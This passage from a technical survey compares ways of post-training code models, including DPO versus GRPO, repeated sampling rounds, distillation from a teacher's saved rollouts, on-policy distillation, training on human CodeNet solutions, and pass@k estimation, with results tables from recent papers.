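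Later comparisons of DPO with GRPO also change more than the sampling. *Afterburner* (2025) trained models to make programs more efficient by repeatedly revising them based on the results of running them. GRPO did better than DPO, which did better than SFT. The paper attributes GRPO's advantage to online learning, but GRPO also has a different objective from DPO.

### PLUM's repeated rounds

A better test of freshness keeps the training loss the same and changes only how often the model writes new programs. Zhang and colleagues did this in *PLUM*, with both DPO and KTO. In the repeated version, they split the instructions into chunks and updated the model along the way, so later programs came from a newer model. Both versions used the same instructions. The researchers tested the models on 180 LeetCode problems, and their percentages correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

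| Model and method | Before | One round | Repeated rounds | Added by repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen, DPO | 61 | 66 | 67 | 1 |
| CodeQwen, KTO | 61 | 64 | 67 | 3 |
| Magicoder-DS, DPO | 35 | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Magicoder-DS, KTO | 35 | 41 | 41 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated training outperforms offline training on this benchmark. Repeated training never did worse in the four comparisons, but the largest difference was three problems, and they report no reruns with different random seeds. In total, a single round of training added 19 solved problems, and repeating it added six more.

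They expected the benefit to be greatest on hard problems. On the 44 hard problems, repeating helped CodeQwen solve one more with DPO and three more with KTO, while Magicoder-DS solved one fewer with DPO and one more with KTO.

### Three rounds on LiveCodeBench

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) used newer methods and a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The model wrote two programs for each sampled problem. The program that passed more tests became the chosen one, with ties going to the program with fewer errors. This gives usable pairs even when neither program is correct. In the odd-numbers example, program E, which passes two of three tests, would be preferred to program H, which doesn't run.

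They compared plain DPO with three methods that add an exploration bonus, a term in the objective meant to stop the model from abandoning kinds of response it has little evidence about. Their own method, DEPO, makes the bonus larger for responses unlike those in earlier comparisons. All four trained for three rounds, with these pass@1 scores:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
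| None | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The largest gain by far was on medium problems, but plain DPO's 10.7-point gain there may partly reflect a problem with the baseline. Before training, the model solved hard problems almost twice as often as medium ones, whereas every model in *PLUM*'s LiveCodeBench results did much better on medium problems than on hard ones.

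The training problems also came from LiveCodeBench. The test problems were separate, but the model could still learn the benchmark's format and typical tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of models that never trained on it. The study also has no single-round result for code, so it doesn't show how much the second and third rounds added.

Its chat experiments do give results by round. Plain DPO raised a Llama-3-8B model's win rate on one set of prompts to 78.1% after the first round, 87.1% after the second and 91.2% after the third. The same preference model that had labelled the training data judged these comparisons. On GSM8K, where arithmetic answers are either right or wrong, the score rose from 71.8% to 76.7% in the first round, then went to 77.8% in the second and 77.4% in the third. The last two rounds together added 13.1 points to the win rate but only 0.7 to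 the GSM8K score.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested older samples directly, using DEPO on chat data. The final win rate was 92.5% when the current model wrote both responses, and 91.7% when the previous round's model wrote one and the original model wrote the other. The average rewards differed more clearly, at 0.21 and −2.63 respectively.

### Models that judge code

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) makes a larger comparison of fixed and fresh data, using models that judge programs without running them. The researchers gave each model two to five programs, exactly one of them correct, for a competition problem. The model reasoned at length and then named the program it thought was best. The researchers had already run all the programs, so they could check each answer automatically.

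The experiment compared three training methods on models of three sizes. DPO used a fixed set of answers, continuous GRPO collected new answers before every update, and batch GRPO collected them every four updates. All runs had 781 updates. The table shows average accuracy over four test sets, with the cost per update in brackets. Random guessing would score 32.1%.

| Model size | DPO, fixed answers | Batch GRPO | Continuous GRPO |
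|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.1% ($5.95) | 39.0% ($4.32) | 44.4% ($7.81) |
| 7B | 55.9% ($6.40) | 55.5% ($9.59) | 65.1% ($15.10) |
| 14B | 73.9% ($7.09) | 75.3% ($31.14) | 80.5% ($36.99) |

Continuous GRPO was the most accurate at every size, but its lead over DPO shrank from 23 points to less than 7 as the models grew. DPO and batch GRPO were about equal at the two larger sizes.

The smallest DPO model did worse than guessing mainly because it often failed to finish. Only 43% of its responses contained a readable final answer, and the researchers counted the rest as wrong. Roughly half of the readable answers were correct, though the model may have finished more often on easy questions. GRPO penalised badly formatted answers during training, which would have discouraged this failure directly.

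Fresh answers made almost no difference to the larger models on one of the four test sets, a harder one whose wrong programs passed 70 to 90% of their tests. The 7B model scored 51.2% on it with DPO and 53.1% with continuous GRPO, and the 14B model scored 67.6% with DPO and 66.8% with continuous GRPO. The training questions were easy, with wrong programs that passed at most half of their tests. Fresh sampling gave the models new answers to the same easy questions, so it may not have taught them much about programs that were nearly correct.

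Learning from wrong answers sometimes mattered more than using fresh answers. Models trained to imitate their own correct answers, collected anew before every update, scored 52.7% at 7B and 67.2% at 14B, below DPO on fixed answers at both sizes.

The methods differed in more than freshness. The wrong answers in the DPO data came equally from models of all three sizes, so each model trained partly on other models' answers. Batch GRPO also differed from continuous GRPO in how it limited each update. Lanchantin and colleagues found that less frequent refreshing matched or beat fully online training in mathematics. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that their own result differs because of their longer reasoning and later improvements to GRPO. They didn't repeat their runs with different random seeds.

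Fixed data may also suit judging programs better than writing them. A model choosing among at most five programs picks the correct one fairly often even by chance, so its samples usually include both right and wrong answers. Such a mix is much less likely when a model writes programs for hard problems.

### The cost of fresh samples

Over all 781 updates, continuous GRPO would cost about $28,900 for the 14B judge and DPO about $5,500, including its dataset. These figures assume $10.60 per hour for one Nvidia H200 chip. DPO's cost hardly changed with model size because much of it went into the dataset, which the researchers could use for all three models.

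The same number of updates can therefore take different amounts of compute. A 14B model trained with DPO was more accurate than a 7B model trained with continuous GRPO, and took less than half as much compute to train. A developer with a fixed amount of compute for training might do better to train a larger model on fixed data, although that model would need more compute to run. Neither *Aletheia* nor Xu and colleagues' study gave the competing methods equal amounts of compute.

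Batch GRPO refreshes its samples less often than continuous GRPO, but at 14B it used only 16% less compute because it still needed new answers for every question. The large saving comes from using each sample more times or generating fewer samples.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) timed a variant of GRPO on models that write code and found that sampling and model updates took most of each training iteration. The variant's extra reward calculations added 0.1 seconds, less than 0.02% of the total, which implies that an iteration lasted more than eight minutes.

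Every new program also has to run against its tests. *Aletheia*'s GRPO runs used 64 questions per update and 16 answers to each. If a code-writing model trained at the same scale on problems with 25 tests each, it would need 25,600 test runs per update and about 20 million in all. Ordinary processors can do this work in parallel, so it doesn't have to take long, but the developer needs a sandbox that can handle that many runs.

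Chat experiments show a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with offline DPO, which took 0.92 hours, and with three rounds of iterative DPO, which took 2.67 hours. The average win rate was 63.3% with offline DPO, 61.8% after the second iterative round and 72.7% after the third.

Fresh samples can also make bad labels more harmful. When the researchers flipped 45% of the original preference labels, offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6%. Iterative DPO labelled new responses using a preference model trained on the same faulty data, and its win rate fell to 19.3% in the first round and 11.3% by the third. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still had the higher win rate, at 54.4% compared with 49.1% for offline DPO. Incomplete tests carry a similar risk for code models.

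Developers can also train on fixed data first and draw fresh samples later. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) sampled and tested 100 programs per problem from a 7B model to build SFT and DPO data. It grouped programs with the same structure and kept one from each group, so that near-copies didn't dominate. It then ran GRPO, starting from the DPO-trained model. Correctness was unstable at first because dividing rewards by their standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. Rounding made it much more stable.

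## Learning from a stronger model's attempts or from people's solutions

A model that never solves a problem can't supply a correct program for it, however often a developer collects fresh samples, but a stronger model or a human programmer can. The experiments that swapped sources could show little of this advantage, because most of their outside programs came from models about as strong as the one being trained, or weaker. Only *PLUM* used much larger models, but its instructions were fairly easy.

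### Reusing a teacher's saved attempts

Distillation means training a student model on the output of a stronger teacher model. Developers often train the teacher with reinforcement learning and throw away the programs it wrote during that training. The finished teacher then writes new programs, and the student imitates those that pass their tests. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) tested whether students could learn from the discarded programs instead.

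Their coding teacher was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that they trained with GRPO on short Python tasks for 120 steps. Each step used 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, which gave 61,440 attempts at 3,840 tasks. GRPO had already recorded which attempts passed all their tests and how probable each one was under the teacher. The researchers used these records as follows:

1. They took the 338 tasks that the teacher had solved in all 16 attempts. For each task they kept the passing program with the highest average log-probability per token, and trained the student to imitate it. They call this step a warm start.
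2. They took the 2,914 tasks that the teacher had solved in some attempts but not others. For each task they paired the most probable passing program with the most probable failing one.
3. They sorted these pairs from the tasks the teacher solved most often to those it solved least often, and trained the student on them with DPO.

The teacher had never solved the other 588 tasks, so they went unused. If a teacher had written the eight programs for the odd-numbers problem, with A its most probable passing program and E its most probable failing one, the student would train to prefer A over E.

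The researchers chose probable programs because DPO can saturate on programs that the student would almost never write. They found that the teacher's probabilities were a reasonable guide to the student's, since the program to which a student gave the highest probability was often among the teacher's top few. They also tried training each student to imitate the passing attempt to which it gave the highest probability, which requires running every saved attempt through each new student. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, this scored 1.1 to 1.2 points higher than using the teacher's probabilities. In coding it scored 0.4 points lower, which is within the margin of error.

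The table compares the full recipe with two kinds of imitation. Each score is the average pass rate over eight samples per problem, and the last column includes the standard deviation across those samples.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Imitating new teacher programs | Imitating random saved passes | Warm start, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 17.4 | 22.8 | 8.5 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
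| SmolLM3-3B, HumanEval+ | 17.6 | 44.4 | 41.0 | 43.4 ± 1.7 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, HumanEval+ | 25.7 | 21.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 ± 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval+ | 50.2 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 76.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP+ | 14.0 | 17.5 | 4.2 | 23.3 ± 1.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MBPP+ | 30.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 ± 1.8 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, MBPP+ | 23.5 | 24.3 | 21.0 | 26.0 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP+ | 48.8 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.0 ± 0.9 |

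The recipe improved every student on both benchmarks. On average, students trained with it scored 0.89 points higher than students trained to imitate new teacher programs (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +1.91), so the two methods were about equal. The researchers trained each student only once per method, so the interval covers only the noise in testing.

The recipe's whole lead came from two of the eight comparisons. It was ahead by 7.0 points for LFM2.5 on HumanEval+ and by 5.8 for Qwen2.5 on MBPP+, but slightly to moderately behind in five of the other six. The LFM2.5 result may partly reflect a poor baseline, because the researchers used a learning rate five times as high when that student imitated new programs, and it ended below its starting score on HumanEval+.

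Still, the recipe did this with far less data. The new programs came from 163,840 attempts at all 20,480 tasks and supplied 16,702 training examples, about five times as many as the saved attempts did. The recipe saved little computation here, because writing the new programs took only about two GPU-hours. It would save more with a big teacher that reasons at length.

The Qwen3-4B student started from the same base model as the teacher, so the earliest saved attempts were effectively its own. Reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's scores to 74.9 on HumanEval+ and 63.8 on MBPP+. The student slightly exceeded both by training on the saved record of that process, without writing any programs during training.

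### Correct programs that make bad examples

Training Qwen2.5-1.5B to imitate randomly chosen passing attempts from its teacher cut its score by half on HumanEval+ and by more than two thirds on MBPP+. An attempt can pass its tests and still be a poor example, because the tests run only the code, while the student learns to imitate the entire response. In one 6,945-token response, the teacher wrote a correct function for removing duplicates from a list, then continued with unrelated code for Android phones. Another passing attempt at the same task was 114 tokens long and had a higher average probability.

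Choosing by probability doesn't reliably remove such text. Once a model starts repeating a word, it assigns each further repetition a high probability, which raises the average. Among the 3,252 programs chosen by probability, 34 ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens, compared with 14 when Tiwari and colleagues chose at random. After learning to imitate the most probable passing programs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored only 10.8 on HumanEval+, well below its starting score. With the full recipe it scored 21.3, so the damage was not an unavoidable result of learning from a teacher.

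### Weak students and the warm start

Tiwari and colleagues report that DPO without the warm start makes weak students collapse, but they tested this only in mathematics. In the clearest case, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, solved 3.8% of MATH500 before training and 4.3% after DPO on the selected pairs, so it failed to learn rather than getting worse. With the warm start followed by DPO, it reached 17.1%, still below the 18.6% from imitating random passing attempts and the 23.2% from imitating new teacher solutions.

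All of Gemma's improvement came from the warm start. In a second experiment, with a larger teacher, Gemma scored 16.7% after the warm start and 16.6% after DPO. The warm start used only 1,495 solutions, yet it raised Gemma's score on GSM8K's school math problems from 2.0% to 32.2%. So few examples probably taught the model more about how to set out and finish an answer than about mathematics.

LFM2.5-1.2B gained from both stages. With the same larger teacher, it scored 46.9% on MATH500 after DPO alone, 52.6% after the warm start alone and 54.1% after both. The three stronger students did well with DPO alone in most cases.

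The students that struggled were those that gave the lowest probability to the chosen solutions, as we would expect from saturation. But with only five students, it's hard to tell whether this was the cause or whether those students were just weaker in general. Gemma, for example, gave the lowest probability to the teacher's solutions and was also by far the worst at mathematics.

The coding experiments left out Gemma, which can't process long enough texts, and had no runs with DPO alone, so it isn't known whether the same failure occurs in code. Adding DPO after the warm start did raise scores on MBPP+. SmolLM3-3B went from 30.0 to 47.2 with the warm start and then to 51.0 with DPO. LFM2.5 stayed at about 23 with the warm start and reached 26.0 with DPO.

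None of these students trained on its own attempts, except Qwen3-4B, whose teacher began as the same model. The study compares different ways of using a teacher's programs, so it doesn't directly show whether the student's own programs would have been better.

### Training on people's solutions

People have been submitting programs to online coding contests for decades, and the contest sites have already run them. In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the Python solutions in CodeNet, a collection of about 14 million such programs for roughly 4,000 problems. They did not sample or run any new programs. Training the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, took less than 30 hours on one GPU.

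The training method is like GRPO, except that people wrote the programs. Each group holds four solutions to one problem, at least one correct and at least one incorrect. The reward for an incorrect solution depends on how it failed, which keeps some of the information that a pass-or-fail reward discards. The table shows a hypothetical group, with three ways of turning rewards into weights. Training makes the model more likely to write programs with positive weights and less likely to write those with negative weights.

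| Result of running the solution | Reward | Reward minus the average of the other three | GRPO-style weight | Exponential of the GRPO-style weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 1.0 | +1.53 | +1.56 | 4.77 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.1 | +0.07 | +0.07 | 1.07 |
| Runs out of time | −0.5 | −0.47 | −0.48 | 0.62 |
| Does not compile | −1.0 | −1.13 | −1.15 | 0.32 |

In this group, the solution with the wrong answer has a slightly positive weight because the other two failures are worse. The exponential version is close to SFT because its weights are all positive, so the model imitates even the program that doesn't compile, only less strongly.

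The 7B model's scores on APPS+, a version of the APPS set, were as follows:

| Training | Introductory, pass@1 | Interview, pass@1 | Competition, pass@1 | Introductory, pass@10 | Interview, pass@10 | Competition, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 7.01 | 1.42 | 11.90 | 25.70 | 8.22 |
| SFT | 9.21 | 11.30 | 1.38 | 16.50 | 30.30 | 6.29 |
| Reward minus others' average | 6.98 | 10.31 | 2.06 | 13.80 | 27.80 | 8.04 |
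| GRPO-style weights | 7.72 | 12.14 | 2.67 | 14.70 | 30.20 | 11.54 |
| Exponential weights | 7.14 | 11.09 | 2.38 | 15.10 | 30.30 | 9.97 |

On competition problems, the hardest group, GRPO-style weights raised pass@1 from 1.42% to 2.67% and pass@10 from 8.22% to 11.54%. SFT barely changed pass@1 and lowered pass@10 to 6.29%. So the same collection of human solutions helped or hurt on these problems depending on whether training also used the failures. SFT did better than GRPO-style weights on introductory problems and about equally well on interview problems.

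The 0.5B model needed imitation to improve much. It initially passed only 0.06% of its attempts at APPS+ interview problems. GRPO-style weights raised this to 0.59%, while SFT raised it to 1.87% and the exponential weights, which resemble SFT, to 2.15%. Similarly, in mathematics, contrasting good and bad answers helped Gemma little until it had imitated some good ones.

Before training, the 7B model scored lower on introductory problems (4.5%) than on interview problems (7.0%), and the gap was much wider with ten attempts. This is unexplained, since introductory problems should be easier. Xu and colleagues' models, tested on the original APPS, solved about four times as many introductory problems as interview problems within five attempts.

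The reversed order persists after every kind of training, so it probably comes from the introductory problems or from how the researchers tested the models. Perhaps more of the introductory problems ask for a function instead of a complete program, and the models often answered in the wrong form. The 0.5B model's results also suggest a problem with form, since it solved 36.2% of MBPP before training but passed only 0.03% of its attempts at introductory problems in APPS+.

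If the baseline was too low for such a reason, part of each gain may come from learning the expected format. Learning the format can't easily explain the competition results, because SFT would also have taught it, yet SFT brought no gain there. But the competition scores are low, and Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs. On the easier MBPP tasks, the 7B model fell from 64.4% to 64.0% with GRPO-style weights.

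The study shows that a model can learn from people's successes and failures with few resources. It has no on-policy arm, however, so the same model might have learned more from its own attempts at the same problems.

### DeepSeek-R1: imitation against reinforcement learning

The best-known case of learning from a stronger model comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's first major reasoning model. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely with GRPO, then used it to produce 800,000 examples. It fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on these examples, without using reinforcement learning on them.

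DeepSeek also tested the alternative. It took Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models it had distilled into, and ran reinforcement learning on it directly for more than 10,000 steps, using problems in mathematics, code and science. These are the pass@1 scores, with AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for comparison:

| Model | Training | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | Several stages of SFT and reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 79.8 |
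| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating R1 | 57.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Imitating R1 | 53.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitating R1 | 37.6 | 55.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, the 32B model scored 17 points higher when it imitated R1 than when it learned from its own attempts. This gap is far larger than any in the experiments that swapped sources between models of similar strength. A model less than half the size that imitated R1 also did better than the 32B model that learned from its own attempts.

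This is strong evidence that a much better teacher can outweigh the drawbacks of unfamiliar text. It provides little evidence about the effect of the programs' source alone, because the two 32B models also differed in training method and in how much they could learn from their data. R1's examples contained reasoning that the smaller model might never have produced on its own.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher. R1's ability came from on-policy reinforcement learning on a much larger model, so the students distilled from it benefited indirectly from on-policy training. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical, but that progress beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also predicts that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the small models substantially.

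A newer experiment had the opposite result. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate a 27-billion-parameter teacher's attempts at repairing software projects. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 57.9% to 54.8%. A reinforcement learning run listed for comparison reached 59.2%.

Several differences could explain this. DeepSeek curated its examples and trained base models, while He et al. kept the teacher's failed and unfinished attempts and trained a student that had already been instruction-tuned. They expect that keeping only successful attempts would have recovered part of the loss. The gap between their teacher and student was also smaller, so the student had less to gain. Imitation's lead in the DeepSeek report therefore doesn't establish that it beats reinforcement learning for small models in general.

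### On-policy distillation

When a student model imitates a teacher's programs, both the text it trains on and the knowledge in that text come from the teacher. The student can instead write its own programs and learn from their test results. In on-policy distillation, the student also writes its own programs but learns from the teacher, which computes the probability it would have assigned to each token at that position.

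Liu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Pullback*, give a simple form of the method. The token $y_t$ receives the score

$$
A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})
$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, $x$ the problem and $y_{<t}$ everything that the student has written so far. A positive score makes the token more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

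Suppose the student's program F for the odd-numbers problem wrongly counts positions from one. At the token that sets the starting position, the student gave "1" a probability of 0.70, and the teacher would have given it 0.05. The score is $\log(0.05/0.70)$, about −2.6. The two models may agree closely on the other tokens, which would put those scores near zero. A test would show only that the program fails, while the teacher's score identifies the token where it went wrong. The method doesn't need tests, but the student also learns any mistakes the teacher would make.

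These scores, averaged over the student's own programs, measure the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. The method therefore pushes the student towards the part of the teacher's behaviour that the student can already produce, consistent with the mode-seeking that Tajwar and colleagues described. Most of the feedback lowers the probability of tokens the student generated. In one mathematics run, Liu and colleagues found that 83.5% of the feedback's total size came from tokens to which the student assigned a higher probability than the teacher did.

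He and colleagues tested this method in the same experiment where imitation failed. The student worked on 5,000 repair tasks, reading files and running commands in real projects, and the teacher scored only the tokens the student wrote. The table includes two harder benchmarks of the same kind, and each score is the average of four test runs.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
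|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Imitating the teacher's attempts | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.2 | not reported | not reported |
| On-policy distillation, scoring the token written | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |
| On-policy distillation, scoring the student's likeliest tokens | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |

Both versions of on-policy distillation improved the student on all three benchmarks, while imitation made it worse on all three. These runs used the same tasks, tools and limit on each attempt. The reinforcement learning score is lower, but it comes from a separate system, UniAgent, so it is less directly comparable.

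In another version, the researchers collected each student's attempts once, before training, had the teacher score them, and trained the student on the stored scores. The students still improved, and this version used 59 to 73% fewer GPU-hours than the one that kept sampling new attempts during training.

### Whose text, or what kind of feedback?

He and colleagues point out two possible causes of the seven-point gap on SWE-bench Verified between imitation and the better version of on-policy distillation. With on-policy distillation, the student trained on its own text instead of the teacher's, and it also received a probability for each token instead of a single example to copy. To separate these causes, they would have needed to train a student on the teacher's attempts using the teacher's token probabilities.

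Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs*, made a comparison of that kind on short programs. They had a teacher write solutions to a fixed set of coding instructions, then trained students on the same solutions with different uses of the teacher's probabilities. The scores are averages of HumanEval and MBPP:

| Training on the teacher's programs | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B |
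|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 69.9 |
| Plain imitation | 61.5 | 70.8 |
| Imitation weighted by the teacher's probabilities | 64.6 | 72.5 |
| Weights from a reverse-divergence estimate | 61.6 | 75.9 |
| Hybrid method | 66.4 | 77.4 |

The hybrid method raises the student's probability for the teacher's token wherever the student gives it a lower probability than the teacher does. At each position, it also samples one alternative token from the student and lowers that token's probability if the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does. The student never generates a whole program during training, so nearly all the text is off-policy.

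Plain imitation changed the students' scores by less than a point, while the hybrid method, using the same programs, raised them by 4.4 and 7.5 points. Much of on-policy distillation's advantage over imitation could therefore come from the richer feedback rather than from the student's own text. The results don't show how much, because the student's own text may matter more for repairing a software project than for writing a short function. A repair takes many steps, and an early mistake leads the student into situations that the teacher's attempts never contain.

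### When the teacher's feedback goes wrong

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text written by the student, and its feedback can become unreliable when that text is far from what the teacher would have written. In mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues found places where the penalties suddenly jumped and the teacher's predictions of the next token became less certain. They weakened the feedback just after such jumps. In a coding experiment with a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student, the ordinary method raised the student's average score on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench from 44.3 to 52.6, while the modified method raised it to 54.7. The teacher scored 63.0.

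A weak student can also do worse with on-policy distillation than with SFT. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, report a pass@1 of 22.9% on HumanEval for the ordinary on-policy method, compared with 26.9% for SFT. They attribute such failures to poor early samples and to a loss based on the forward divergence, which produces extremely large updates when the student gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. They replaced the teacher's distribution with an intermediate one that gives more weight to tokens likely under both models, and moved gradually back to the teacher's during training. This raised the score to 29.0%.

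Training can also fail here while the loss falls. When He and colleagues scored the student's most likely tokens, a model from the GLM family began producing severely repetitive output as its loss kept decreasing. Scoring only the token the student had generated avoided the problem.

Developers can also train a student on the teacher's text before training it on text it wrote itself. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model that averaged 22.8 after imitation and 29.6 after they added on-policy distillation. When they started with their hybrid method instead of imitation, the model averaged 30.2 before on-policy distillation and 33.4 after it.

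## Hard problems and repeated sampling

When training raises a model's pass rate, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only be solving more reliably the problems it used to solve occasionally. One attempt per problem can't distinguish between these, so researchers sample many programs for each problem and check whether any pass. Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, with much less from preference pairs.

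### Estimating pass@k

If each independent attempt at a problem passes with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice $p$ is unknown. Drawing exactly $k$ programs gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which is a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues, in the Codex paper, drew a larger number of programs, $n$, and counted the passes, $c$. They then calculated how often $k$ programs picked at random from the $n$ would include a pass. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ programs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures, which gives:

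$$
\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]
$$

In the odd-numbers example, three of eight programs pass. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight, and in 10 of them both programs fail, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 64%. For pass@4 it is 1 − 5/70, or 93%. For pass@6 it is 100%, because only five programs failed, so any six include at least one that passes.

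The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any $k$ of the $n$ programs are $k$ independent attempts, so they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The average over all possible groups of $k$ programs therefore has the same expected value, $(1-p)^k$.

Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and $n$ and $k$ are both 2, so the true pass@2 is 75%. When zero, one or two programs pass, this substitution gives 0%, 75% or 100%, with an expected value of 62.5%. The unbiased formula gives 0%, 100% or 100%, with an expected value of 75%.

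### Why one attempt and many attempts can disagree

Suppose a narrow model solves each problem in half of the set with probability 0.8 per attempt and never solves the rest, while a broad model solves each problem in the whole set with probability 0.2 per attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 48.8% |
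| 4 | 49.9% | 59.0% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 97.2% |

The narrow model is twice as good with one attempt, but the broad model overtakes it at the fourth. The narrow model is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a working program on the first attempt, and the broad model is better for someone who can test sixteen programs and keep one that passes.

### Why hard problems give few pairs

Since a preference pair needs a pass and a failure, the probability that $n$ of a model's own samples give a usable one is

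$$
1-p^n-(1-p)^n
$$

With eight attempts per problem, the broad model would get a usable pair on 83% of the problems and the narrow model on 42%, even though the narrow model has the higher pass@1.

If a model passes a problem 1% of the time, eight samples have only an 8% chance of yielding a usable pair. The chance rises to 72% with 128 samples, and reaching 95% takes 299. On a problem this hard, $p^n$, the chance that all $n$ samples pass, is practically zero, so the chance of a pair is almost exactly pass@n. A stronger model that passes the same problem 30% of the time would supply a pair from eight samples 94% of the time, but training the weaker model on two programs it would almost never write may help it little.

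A model can fail 128 times in a row on a problem it can occasionally solve. If its true pass rate were 2.3%, this would happen about 5% of the time. A developer who discards every problem with no passes in 128 attempts will therefore lose some solvable ones.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same result, so DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards these groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that on hard problems, training with this filter pushes the model to avoid failures more than to repeat its rare successes. They prove that, for a problem with pass rate $p$ and groups of $G$ attempts, the filter multiplies the average weight of a failing answer by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$ and that of a passing answer by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$. With a pass rate of 10% and groups of eight, these factors are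 1.92 and 1.00.

The theorem doesn't quite establish the argument. In a group of eight answers where one passes, GRPO gives the passing answer a weight of +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38, and the weights sum to zero. The discarded groups had no effect on the model anyway. So for any one problem, the filter increases the total upward and downward weights by the same factor.

The remedy did work in mathematics, where Gan and colleagues doubled the weight of correct answers whenever fewer than half of a group's answers were correct. On both models they trained, this raised average accuracy about five points above the best of the other methods, and average pass@k almost six points. The extra weight on rare successes may have helped without correcting any bias in the filter.

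When every attempt fails, a developer can still rank programs by the number of tests they pass, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues did in their LiveCodeBench experiment. A developer can also use the error messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) show feedback such as test results to a copy of the model, then train the model without the feedback to match the copy's predictions. If program F returned 1 where the test expected 12, a copy that could see this might be less likely to count positions from one. Agrawal and colleagues report better results than GRPO on code, and derive a link between their objective and the chance of success over repeated attempts. Their method relies on the model doing better, on average, when it has the feedback.

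### The case that training only repeats known solutions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more frequent but doesn't add new ones. They compared models before and after training with pass-or-fail rewards, typically drawing 128, 256 or 1,024 answers per problem. None of the training used preference pairs.

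They tested two code models, both trained with GRPO. Code-R1 started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems from LeetCode and TACO. DeepCoder-14B started from a Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They tested Code-R1 on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and DeepCoder only on LiveCodeBench. The trained models did better than their starting models when given few attempts per problem, but worse when given many.

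The paper shows the code results as graphs, without exact values, but it lists which problems Code-R1 and its starting model solved among about fifty consecutive LiveCodeBench problems. The starting model solved 23 and Code-R1 solved 20. Both solved 19 of the same problems, so after training the model solved one new problem and no longer solved four others.

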